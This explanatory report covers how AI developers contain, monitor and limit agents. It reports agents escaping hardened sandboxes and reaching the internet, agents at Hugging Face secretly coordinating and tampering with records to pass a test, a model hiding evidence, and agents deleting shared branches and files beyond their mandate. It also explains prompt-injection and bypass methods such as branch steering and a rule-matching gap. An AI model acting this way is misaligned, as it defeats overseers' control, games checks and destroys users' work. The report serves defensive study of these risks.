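OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused training for two weeks. Under its new procedures, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, an agent could take about 160 actions in that hour. An hour is a great improvement on four and a half days, but it begins only when a monitor detects something.

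In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The proposal would apply earlier in a model's life than Google's safety cases do.

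By late October OpenAI had moved frontier training offline and set its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. OpenAI reports in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI deserves credit for looking for these escape routes, since it is far better to find them in a drill. The results suggest that nobody should assume an offline environment is isolated. The American agencies advise developers to design their controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in them.

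OpenAI has since described two further measures. If its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. For research jobs, a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Anthropic responded in October by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate. It had also built a classifier to detect models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. DeepMind's roadmap reserves this kind of synchronous response for the most dangerous actions.

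Anthropic also checked its recent internal evaluations for escapes. It found that models had used several mistakes staff had made in configuring sandboxes, but none of these had compromised outside systems. The company thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the website incidents. It adds that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it can't rely on careful wording.

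Taking agents offline will eventually be a problem for both companies, because customers will use these models on the live web, and a developer that tests only on an imitation of it learns less about how they behave there. Imitations also break, as the practice visa form did, and a model may notice that they are imitations. In the long term, giving agents live access to a short list of consenting websites during evaluations, with a monitor that can block individual actions, would probably be better than a complete ban. The ban is still a sensible first step for a company that has just found out how little of its agents' behavior it was seeing.

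### Whether detection has fallen behind

Ritika Verma, an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks the developers' response to the summer's incidents has been lopsided. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), Verma grants that they moved quickly to lock things down, but argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* similarly warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

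Claude's hacking tests are the strongest support for Verma. Containment failed in about the simplest way possible, through a connection that should have been closed. A monitor that reported live traffic from a supposedly offline test would have exposed the connection at once. Anthropic had little reason to look because it believed the containment was in place.

The Hugging Face incident also supports the argument for real-time monitoring. The message board was busy by the evening of 8 July and the attack began on 11 July, so an alert that first evening would have given OpenAI more than two days to stop the runs. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute all lacked real-time monitoring in the incidents they reported that summer. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that security specialists at the Black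 Hat conference found this more surprising than the escapes.

The website incidents fit less well. Detection was slow there too, but the delay did little extra damage, and limits on which sites the agents could reach would have prevented most of the trouble. OpenAI's September scare is probably the closest to a failure of containment alone, because the company saw that a model had gained internet access and stopped training. The British tests had no barrier to the internet, and a general-purpose monitor did detect something odd. The Medicare incident could be classified either way, depending on when OpenAI found out.

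Both developers have since invested in detection, and Anthropic's new classifier is as much a detector as a barrier, so it would be too strong to call the response lopsided if that means they only built barriers. The response is still lopsided in a narrower sense, because speed is easier to measure than detection. OpenAI's 35 seconds run from an order to halt and its 30 minutes from a detection, so it can time both. The share of bad behaviour that its monitors recognise is much harder to establish, for the same reasons that recall is hard to measure at DeepMind. A company may therefore become very fast at stopping the incidents it detects without knowing how many it misses.

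People also disagree about how serious an incident is once they have seen it. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, an Institute for Security and Technology report that Verma helped write, sets out a scale of warnings up to Level 5. In August the institute placed the summer's incidents at Level 2, for isolated or sporadic cases. Yet the criteria for Level 4 include three or more warning signs in a single case and evidence of strategic concealment. The institute counted three signs in the British case, where Mythos 5 had also hidden evidence of its actions. Perhaps an incident has to meet every criterion for Level 4, including widespread occurrence. Either way, a company would need a clearer rule before it could use the scale to decide when to shut something down. RAND notes that developers' safety frameworks also lack clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

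Researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack think improved security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

### Tests and ordinary use

The most dramatic incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, with some safety filters switched off and a path to the internet open. Customers rarely use agents under those conditions. OpenAI stresses that models in development may not have completed their safety training, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four hacking-test incidents is unlikely when nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The Institute for Security and Technology calls the incidents "deployment" cases because the agents reached live systems, but this uses the word loosely, since nobody had put the agents to work for customers.

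These grounds don't justify dismissing all the incidents. A customer could easily ask an agent to fill in a form on a page that then fails to load. The website cases are milder than the break-ins but give customers a better idea of what to expect. They can't show how often such incidents happen, because Anthropic selected only cases that had gone wrong.

Many of the incidents occurred in tests, but this matters less for DeepMind's argument because a developer's test is itself an internal use of a model. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development.

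The incidents give less support to the more alarming part of DeepMind's case, that an agent might have a hidden goal of its own. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the agents in the summer's cases were focused on finishing a task, or appearing to finish it, and had no broader aim. Even so, the agents at Hugging Face coordinated in secret and tampered with their records just to pass a test. A company that had planned only for honest mistakes would have been poorly prepared to stop them.

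## How Google limits what an agent may do

An agent that could open only the practice visa form could not have submitted the real one, whether it was confused, overeager or hostile. Google described its approach to such limits in May 2025, a year before the AI Control Roadmap, in the paper by Díaz and colleagues. The paper deals mainly with prompt injection and honest mistakes, and much less with agents that work against their developers. It presents an "aspirational framework", in the words of its abstract, so it describes Google's aims rather than what every Google agent did at the time. Google has since built versions of the paper's main ideas into Chrome, its cloud platform and a coding tool.

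### Two risks and three principles

Díaz and colleagues are chiefly worried about two risks, one of which is rogue actions, meaning anything an agent does that is unintended, harmful or against policy. Prompt injection is a key cause, but a misunderstanding can also lead to one. An agent told to "email Mike about the project update" might pick the wrong Mike. It might also misread the buttons on a complicated website and buy something by accident.

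The other risk is leaking sensitive data. An attacker can get an agent to read private data and send it out through a step that looks harmless. For example, when an agent opens a web page, the page's owner sees the address it requested, so an attacker can have the agent add a customer's details to the end of that address. The two risks overlap, since emailing the customer list to a stranger is both a rogue action and a leak. But leaks are harder to guard against than deletions, because the agent only has to read and send, which are routine parts of its work, and restoring a backup doesn't undo a leak.

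The paper proposes three principles to address these risks. The first is that every agent must have well-defined human controllers. The system around the agent has to identify who may instruct it and distinguish their instructions from any other text the agent reads. If a team shares an agent, the agent needs its own identity, so that one person's request doesn't expose another person's files.

The second principle is that an agent's powers must have limits. Díaz and colleagues go further than ordinary least privilege and want permissions to change with the task, so that a general-purpose agent can't delete files while it is helping someone write a story. They also say the agent must not be able to extend its own permissions, and users must be able to inspect and withdraw whatever they have granted. Flynn developed the same idea in 2026, when he proposed to Kahn that access be tied to the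 current task. Google's *Agent security* gives the simple example of an agent that prints shipping labels and sees only the name and address it needs for each order.

The third principle is that people must be able to observe what an agent does and, where feasible, how it plans. Developers should keep logs and label each available action, for instance by whether it only reads data or also changes something. Automated safeguards need those labels to identify which actions deserve attention.

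The first principle is the hardest to meet because language models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from other text. The software around the model therefore has to keep the two separate.

### The policy engine step by step

Google's first layer of defence is what it calls a policy engine, a piece of conventional software that sits outside the model. It works in four steps:

1. The model decides on an action, such as "purchase item", and requests it.
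2. The engine intercepts the request before anything happens.
3. It compares the request with rules that people wrote beforehand. The rules can take account of how risky the action is, the current context and what the agent has already done.
4. It allows the action, blocks it or asks the user to confirm.

The engine applies its rules regardless of whether the model judges an action to be a good idea, so a planted instruction that persuades the model has no effect on them. In an example from *How Google secures AI Agents* (Chuvakin, 2025), a user wants an agent to set up a virtual machine, but a prompt injection makes the agent try to delete all the databases instead. The engine looks up the requested action in a manifest, which records properties such as the action's effects and the type of data involved, and blocks the deletion.

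Díaz and colleagues illustrate the engine with a spending rule that blocks any purchase over $500 and requires confirmation between $100 and $500. Suppose an agent is buying furniture and supplies for an office, and requests three orders:

- It orders printer paper for $60. The rule doesn't apply, so the order goes through unless another rule stops it, and nobody has to look at it.
- It orders a chair for $240. The engine holds the order and asks the user, and the agent gets the chair only if the user confirms.
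- It orders a desk for $700. The engine blocks the order without asking. If the user really wants the desk, they have to buy it themselves or get the rule changed.

The outcome is the same whether the agent misread the request, went beyond it or followed an instruction planted on a furniture website. But the rule limits the size of each order, not the total, so eight $90 orders would cost $720 without triggering a prompt. A developer could add a daily limit, since the engine can take earlier actions into account, but would have to anticipate the problem first. The rule also doesn't check what the agent is buying, so a $60 order for the wrong paper would go through.

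The second example makes more use of the agent's history. An engine might stop an agent that has just processed data from a known suspicious source from sending email outside the company, unless the user approves. Suppose the agent opens an attachment from a sender the company has flagged. The engine records this, and when the agent tries to email an outside address a moment later, the engine holds the message and asks the user to approve it. The engine can apply this rule without determining whether the attachment contained a planted instruction.

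The words "known" and "just" limit this rule. An instruction hidden in a document from a trusted supplier would not trigger it, because nobody has flagged the supplier. The rule might also miss an attack through the agent's memory. Díaz and colleagues warn that an agent may store a planted instruction as a fact and act on it in a later, unrelated conversation, when the suspicious document is no longer one it has just read.

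### A working engine in Gemini CLI

Google's *Policy engine* describes a version of these limits that people can use today in Gemini CLI, one of the coding agents that Qu and colleagues tested for overeagerness. Google is moving users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, but organisations with business licences can keep the older tool, according to Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026). By default, the agent can read files freely but has to ask before it changes a file or runs a command. If nobody is there to answer, the engine treats "ask" as "deny", which is sensible for an agent that runs overnight.

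Users and administrators can add their own rules, and when several match, the one with the highest priority wins. The engine calculates priority as

final priority = author's level + rule's own priority ÷ 1,000

where the author's level is 5 for an administrator, 4 for a user and 1 for the rules that come with the product. A rule's own priority runs from 0 to 999. If a user writes a rule to allow deletions and gives it 999, it scores 4.999. An administrator's rule against deletions scores 5.001 even with a priority of 1, so the administrator always prevails.

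In a setting named "yolo", a built-in rule approves every tool. Built-in rules rank lowest, so an administrator's ban should still apply. If no such ban exists, the engine gives someone who switches to "yolo" no protection. They are then in much the same position as the Codex users who lost their files after enabling full access.

The rules also work only if they are written correctly. Google's introductory example blocks commands that begin with "rm -rf", which delete a folder and everything in it, but it doesn't match "rm -fr", which does the same thing. In the default setting the engine would still ask the user before running "rm -fr", but in "yolo" it would let the command through. Google also warns that an underscore in the name of an external tool server can make rules fail silently. The engine can give wrong answers like these even though security engineers call such engines deterministic,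 which means that the same request always gets the same answer.

### Why Google adds AI judgment

Some actions are right or wrong depending on what the user wanted, and a fixed rule can't take that into account. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a document and then sends an email. Suppose a manager asks the agent to summarise a contract and email the summary to the client's lawyer. The next day, a line hidden in an invoice tells the agent to summarise the same contract and email the summary to a different outside address. The agent takes the same two steps both times, but the second email is a leak because the manager only asked for the first.

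A rule about emailing after reading would either block both messages or allow both. The company could allow only approved addresses, but then somebody has to approve every new client. It could also ask the user each time, but constant confirmation tires people and leads them to grant too much permission, as *Contextual Agent Security*, a paper from Google, points out (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025).

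Google therefore adds a second layer that uses AI models to judge cases that fixed rules can't handle. Developers train the main model on examples of attacks to ignore planted instructions. Smaller "guard" models scan inputs and outputs for signs of an attack, such as text in a data file that is phrased as a command. A model can also estimate how likely the agent's plan is to lead to a bad outcome. In the contract example, a model given the manager's request could detect that nobody had mentioned the second address.

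This layer isn't enough on its own either, because a new kind of attack may get past the models, and nobody can predict when. Suppose, for illustration, that a guard model catches 99% of planted instructions. An attacker who sends 500 different ones should expect about five to get through. That might be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but not for one that can transfer money. So Díaz and colleagues rely on fixed rules to limit the worst outcomes and on AI judgment for the many cases the rules don't cover.

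The argument is sound, but in many cases only the weaker layer applies. The two contract emails are among them, because the company wants its agent to be able to send summaries to outsiders.

### What Google has added since 2025

The most developed application so far is in Google's browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes several new safeguards for an agent that clicks and types on web pages for the user. One, a model called the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. It has less information than the agent, but its task is simpler.

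Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use during a task. The full design keeps one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate check, also shielded from web content, must find a site relevant before Chrome adds it. An agent shopping for a recipe's ingredients could read the recipe site and fill a basket at a supermarket's site, but could not open the user's email. At launch, Google had implemented only the second list.

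The visa agent lacked this sort of limit. Site lists would have helped only if the check had flagged the real State Department form as out of bounds, and that form might well look relevant to a task about visa forms.

Chrome also uses simpler checks. It asks the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, which it identifies from a list, and before the agent signs in with a saved password. The agent never sees the password. Parker claims less for purchases and messages, saying only that the agent "will try to pause" for permission. For purchases, this is weaker than the spending rule in the 2025 paper, because a model may have to recognise that it is about to buy something.

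Google now offers business customers an engine that evaluates an agent's actions by their meaning. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes how an administrator writes rules in ordinary English, and a language model compares each action the agent proposes with those rules and with the user's request. If a user asks for a summary of their calendar and the agent tries to send an email, the engine should block the email. This check is meant to address the problem of the two contract emails.

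Another of Google's examples suits the method less well. A company forbids automatic refunds above $75, and the model refuses a customer's request for $89. A fixed rule can compare two numbers without error, so it makes little sense to leave the comparison to a language model. The method is more useful for conditions that are hard to write as code, such as checking that the right person has approved an invoice.

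The semantic engine also seems more exposed to manipulation than Chrome's critic, because it reads the conversation history as well as the proposed action. If that history includes documents the agent has opened, an instruction planted in one of them could reach the engine. Google Cloud presents the engine as an addition to access permissions. Google's *Driving Developer Excellence* describes a single gateway that applies both kinds of rule and blocks anything not explicitly allowed.

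### Permissions written for each task

If an agent's permissions change with every task, somebody has to decide what each task requires. Tsai and Bagdasarian propose giving that job to a language model. In their design, Conseca, a model reads the user's request and information the developer considers safe, then writes a short policy for that task alone. Conventional software enforces the policy on every action. Text planted in a file can still mislead the agent, but it never reaches the model that writes the policy, and the enforcing software does not interpret prose.

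One of their sample rules fits the storage clean-up almost exactly. When the task is to organise files, the policy lets the agent delete files only from the temporary folder, and it records the reason in plain language so that a person can check it. An agent under that rule could not erase the only copy of the company's passwords, even if it looked like clutter.

Conseca also avoids a weakness in task-based access by working out the task from the user's request instead of the agent's own account. This works best for short requests, because an agent with a standing instruction to keep the business running would need a very broad policy.

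Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the design on 20 invented tasks involving files and email, with five attempts at each. They also planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security problems to a certain address.

| Rules on the agent | Tasks completed, of 20 (average) | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Everything allowed except deletion | 12.2 | No |
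| No changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Policy written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

Without any rules, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca prevented this in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to do whatever urgent emails asked. With Conseca, the agent completed two fewer of the 20 tasks, partly because the policies denied harmless steps that the task did not strictly require, and the simple agent could not find another way. That seems an acceptable tradeoff, although the test was small and used one planted email.

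The written policies can be flawed as well. One sample policy is supposed to let the agent email only colleagues, but it just checks that the address contains "@work.com", so it would also accept an address ending in "@work.com.example.net". The prototype also treats file names as safe, so an attacker who can get a file with a carefully chosen name into the user's folders could try to influence the policy.

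UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google's semantic engine now uses this design. In Conseca, a model writes the policy and conventional software enforces it, which is why Tsai and Bagdasarian consider the enforcement immune to prompt injection. In Google's product, however, people write the rules and a language model decides each time whether an action complies. This is easier for a business to set up, but the enforcement is no longer guaranteed to be immune to prompt injection.

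### CaMeL and the fixed plan

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers and their co-authors published in 2025, goes further and prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. An ordinary agent reads something, decides what to do next, and repeats, so any document it opens could redirect it. CaMeL splits the work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a small program before the agent opens anything. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted material, but it can only return values for the program to use and can't add steps to the plan.

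Suppose the manager asks the agent to summarise a contract and send the summary to the client's lawyer. The planning model writes a program that opens the contract, has the quarantined model summarise it, and emails the summary to the lawyer's address, which the manager supplied. If a hidden line in the contract tells the agent to send the customer list to someone else, the worst it can do is spoil the summary, because the program has no step that opens the customer list.

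That protects the sequence of steps but not the data passing through them. If the manager had asked the agent to send the summary to "the lawyer named in the contract", an attacker who could edit the contract could change the name. CaMeL therefore runs the program in a special interpreter that, as Tsai and Bagdasarian describe it, tracks which values came from untrusted sources and applies policies to allow or deny each action. A policy could block sending a confidential summary to any address that came from a document. The company has to write these policies, so CaMeL shares some of the difficulty of policy engines.

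A fixed plan makes an agent less flexible. An agent can't plan the steps for a request like "do what my manager's email asks" before it has read the email. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that strict isolation may prevent an agent from completing tasks in an environment that changes while the agent works.

CaMeL's own tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where the agent calls clearly defined tools, such as one for sending email. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. This is much harder because the planner has to prepare for windows and pop-ups it will never see. The average plan grew from about 52 lines of code and five tool calls in AgentDojo to about 213 lines and 41 calls, and roughly half of the plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

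On OSWorld, a test of realistic computer tasks, leading models kept at most 57% of their performance with this version. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because writing out a complete plan helped them. A company using the best models would find it hard to accept losing at least 43% of their performance, except in its most sensitive work.

Foerster and colleagues also found that an attack they call branch steering can get around the defence. Many plans include a step such as "if a cookie notice appears, close it". An attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, the quarantined model reports it as one, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's website while following its plan exactly. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and having a second model confirm the first model's report, but they could design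 attacks against both checks.

A newer study, *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), had better results on websites. Its agent, Baya, also writes its program before it sees any live page. The program calls a fixed set of documented operations instead of clicking on buttons Baya has yet to discover. The researchers prepared these operations for each site, largely by hand.

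| Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds |
| Ordinary agent with browser and programming interface | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| Ordinary agent with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |

Baya was both safer and more successful than the ordinary agents, which is unusual for a security measure, but it took nearly four times as long as the agent with both interfaces and more than five times as long as the one with only a browser. An earlier analysis of the benchmark found that none of its tasks required the agent to take instructions from a web page, the only kind of request Baya can't handle securely, so the success rate doesn't reflect the design's main limitation. The preparation is also a serious obstacle, since somebody would have to repeat it for every website the agent uses.

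Baya doesn't stop an attacker from changing the result of a permitted step either. Chow and colleagues give the example of a dishonest seller who uses a product description to trick the agent into buying a counterfeit. The agent has still followed the plan, because the user asked for a purchase and got one. A spending limit would at least cap the loss, which is a reason to use both methods together. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) examines agents that combine them, with a planner that fixes the steps in advance and a monitor that must allow each one.

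### What the limits do if the agent is misaligned

A spending cap, a ban on deleting databases or a list of permitted websites works as well against a scheming agent as against a confused one, as long as the agent can't change or bypass it. Fixed limits are therefore the part of Google's approach that best fits the insider-threat argument, even though the 2025 paper hardly discusses scheming.

A fixed plan offers much less protection against a misaligned agent, because it depends on a trustworthy planner. Chow and colleagues trust the company that provides the model, and Tsai and Bagdasarian assume an agent that is benevolent but may make mistakes. If the planning model had a harmful goal, it could write the harm into the program, and the interpreter would carry it out. A reviewer could at least read the program before it ran, which is impossible with an agent that chooses each step as it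 goes, but few people would read 213 lines of code closely before letting an agent book a hotel.

Fixed plans do help with a common form of overeagerness, in which an agent looks for a way around an obstacle. When the practice visa form failed to load, an agent following a fixed program would have reported an error and stopped. Baya can rewrite a program that fails, but the new version can use only the operations its designers prepared, so it couldn't have looked for another form.

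AI judges have a different weakness, which is that they can share flaws with the agents they check. Chrome's critic can't read the web page, so an attacker has no direct way to mislead it. But Google built both the critic and the agent with Gemini, and isolating the critic from the web doesn't protect against a flaw they share. Dawn Song's objection to AI supervisors also applies to the critic. Conseca has a similar weakness if a company uses the same model to write the policies and do the work, because a misaligned model could write itself a permissive policy.

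These methods all do little to prevent sabotage through permitted work, such as rigging a comparison of two monitors. The agent would open the right files and save a report in the right folder, so its actions would comply with a policy engine's rules and match the request that an AI judge checks them against.

The policy engine also controls only the requests that pass through it. A coding agent often has permission to run programs, and one approved program can read, change and send many things without making another request. The company then depends on the sandbox around the program. OpenAI's strongest models found ways out of hardened virtual machines when OpenAI asked them to try.

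## Human approval in deployed agents

An agent with tight limits can still need to do things that could go badly wrong, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Google's products handle many of these cases by having the agent stop and ask its user for approval. How often it asks depends on the product's default settings and how much users have changed them.

### What Google's agents ask about

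Gemini Spark works in a user's email, calendar, documents and browser. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Spark should ask before it sends a message, makes a purchase, submits a web form or modifies the user's data. It also asks before editing a shared document and before each web browsing task. The user can see the steps Spark has planned and completed, and the files it has read or changed. When a website needs a password or payment details, Spark may hand over the browser so the user can type them in.

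Google promised at the launch in May 2026 that Spark would never take "high-stakes actions like spending money or sending emails" without checking first, according to GB News' *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail*. But Android Authority found an onboarding screen warning that Spark might sometimes make purchases or share sensitive information without asking. Google also writes on its help page that its safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks. As with purchases in Chrome, the model may sometimes have to recognise for itself when it needs approval.

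Users can also schedule Spark to act at a set time or in response to an event, such as a delayed flight. Google warns that someone who is offline when a schedule runs may be unable to stop an unintended action, and advises against scheduling sensitive tasks. Someone who is watching Spark do something alarming could still easily press the wrong stop button. The one in Chrome's side panel ends only the browsing, and Spark may then continue the task with another tool or with a browser on a remote computer. To cancel the task, the user has to press the stop button in Spark's text box.

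Spark's confirmations in Google's office apps include a link to the affected service, where the user can reverse a change by hand. This works for a calendar event but not for an email that someone has already read.

In Chrome, the user reviews a plan and clicks "Start Task" before the agent begins. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists other steps the agent aims to confirm with the user, including sending messages and scheduling events. The agent may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Taking over is a stronger safeguard than confirming, because the user has to look at the real page. Users can also withdraw the agent's permission to sign in to particular sites, or switch off its browsing.

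Google's coding agents leave more of these choices to the user. By default, the agent in Google's tutorial *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* pauses before it runs a command, writes or deletes a file, or calls an outside service, unless the user has already approved that kind of action. A stricter setting makes it ask before doing anything except reading. Another lets it run commands freely inside a sandbox, and "always-proceed" removes the prompts. The tutorial's "Living dangerously" section introduces a command that removes them for a single session.

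The Antigravity app now groups such choices into four presets, which Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept*, a third-party guide, summarises from Google's documentation:

| Preset | Terminal commands | Files the agent can reach | Web and external tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request Review | Asks every time | Project folders | Asks |
| Default | Runs them in a sandbox, asks outside it | Project and temporary folders | Asks |
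| Auto (preview) | Runs them in a sandbox, uses an automated check outside it | Project and temporary folders | Asks |
| Turbo | Runs them all without a sandbox | The whole file system | Does not ask |

All four presets let the agent edit project files without asking. A user's "deny" rules also apply in all four, so someone who chooses Turbo can still forbid particular commands. Google does not offer Auto to business accounts.

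A single approval often covers more than one action. If a user chooses "Always allow" in Android Studio, Google's tool for building Android apps, permission to write files extends to every related tool, according to Google's *Manage agent permissions*. Antigravity's command-line version saves an approved pattern for the rest of the conversation and runs later commands that match it without asking, according to NewReleases' *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.1.9*. Some users have installed unofficial extensions that click the approval buttons for them. Agentpedia warns that these extensions also click "Always Allow", which can grant the agent lasting permissions the user never considered.

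### How people respond to the prompts

Most of the evidence on approval prompts comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code competes with Google's. Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts according to figures from March 2026, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of requests.

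Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment to test whether people notice dangerous permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

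The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks each action in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%.

The testers also became less careful as they went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a warning they see constantly. But even early in a session, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, may partly explain this.

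Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code, and an engineer might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were easier to spot than many real mistakes. The exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary work, but the gap is so large that a fairer test would probably still find one.

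A comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work they did.

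In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and it missed 17% of them. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, but the August experiment suggests that few people do.

Many users had stopped reviewing individual actions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval. Some of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

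Experience seems to change how people supervise an agent. An earlier Anthropic study covered millions of interactions, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, but they also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

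These users appear to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent work and interrupting it. That may be a better use of their attention, but an interruption isn't necessarily a safety measure, since people also interrupt to add a detail or because they've changed their minds. An interruption also has to come in time, and nobody could have interrupted the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. People who reach 750 sessions are those for whom the agent worked well enough to keep using, so some of the difference may be due to who keeps using it.

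### The deleted branches

Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour includes a case in which an agent deleted branches from a shared code repository. A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, kept either locally on a programmer's own computer or remotely on a server that colleagues also use. In the version Anthropic adapted for publication, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the names of the ones to remove, and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

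By default, Claude Code asked for approval before running commands. Anthropic does not report whether the user accepted a prompt, had turned prompts off, or had already allowed that type of command.

A prompt would have given the user a chance to stop the deletion, but probably only a small one. The user had just asked for a clean-up and would have expected a command that deleted something. To spot the mistake, they would have had to notice that the command applied to the server and work out which branches the pattern matched. If this user was as attentive as the testers early in a session, the chance of stopping the deletion would have been about one in six.

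A prompt that described the consequences would have been more useful. It could have listed the branches, shown that colleagues shared them, and marked any that held work saved nowhere else. The user could then have answered from what they knew about the project, without working out what the command would do.

Anthropic expects auto mode to block the command, because the request was vague and the deletion was destructive and irreversible. But the classifier tends to fail in cases like this. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

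Containment would have been simpler in this case. The company could have blocked the agent's account from deleting remote branches, or kept deleted branches on the server for a month.

### Approval compared with monitoring

Human approval is slower than monitoring, because the agent has to wait until somebody answers. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the finished work in the morning, according to Anthropic. If one of those agents had to ask permission at 1 a.m., it could sit idle until morning. A live monitor usually delays an action only briefly, and an asynchronous one doesn't delay it at all.

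Monitors can also check many more actions than a person can. Spark can run up to 15 tasks at once, and a user who had to approve every step would have little time for anything else. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and from making deletions that would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of chips. The experiment suggests that a person clicking through prompts would have been least likely to notice such actions in a long-running session like this one.

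People understand what they want better than a classifier does. A user may know that a colleague is still working on an old-looking branch, even if nothing in the record shows it. But people may also be easier to persuade. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations from what the classifier reads so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. It found that the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it received Claude's messages and tool results. A person following the session sees the agent's explanations along with its commands. This matters most if the agent is misaligned, since it could describe a harmful step as routine, much as Shah feared that an agent might hide the flaws in its research results.

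Reviewing an agent's action afterward is usually enough for an edited document that a user can restore with one click, but not for money wired abroad. Díaz and colleagues would not leave irreversible actions like that transfer to AI judgment alone. Their caution is still justified, but the experiment suggests that a person clicking "approve" can be a much weaker check than they assumed.

### Why people can't approve everything

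DeepMind's prototype analysed a million coding tasks. If each task had included 20 actions for a person to approve, at ten seconds each, the approvals would have taken about 55,600 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work for one person. Ten seconds is enough to read a short command but hardly enough to find out what it would affect, so a proper review would take several times longer.

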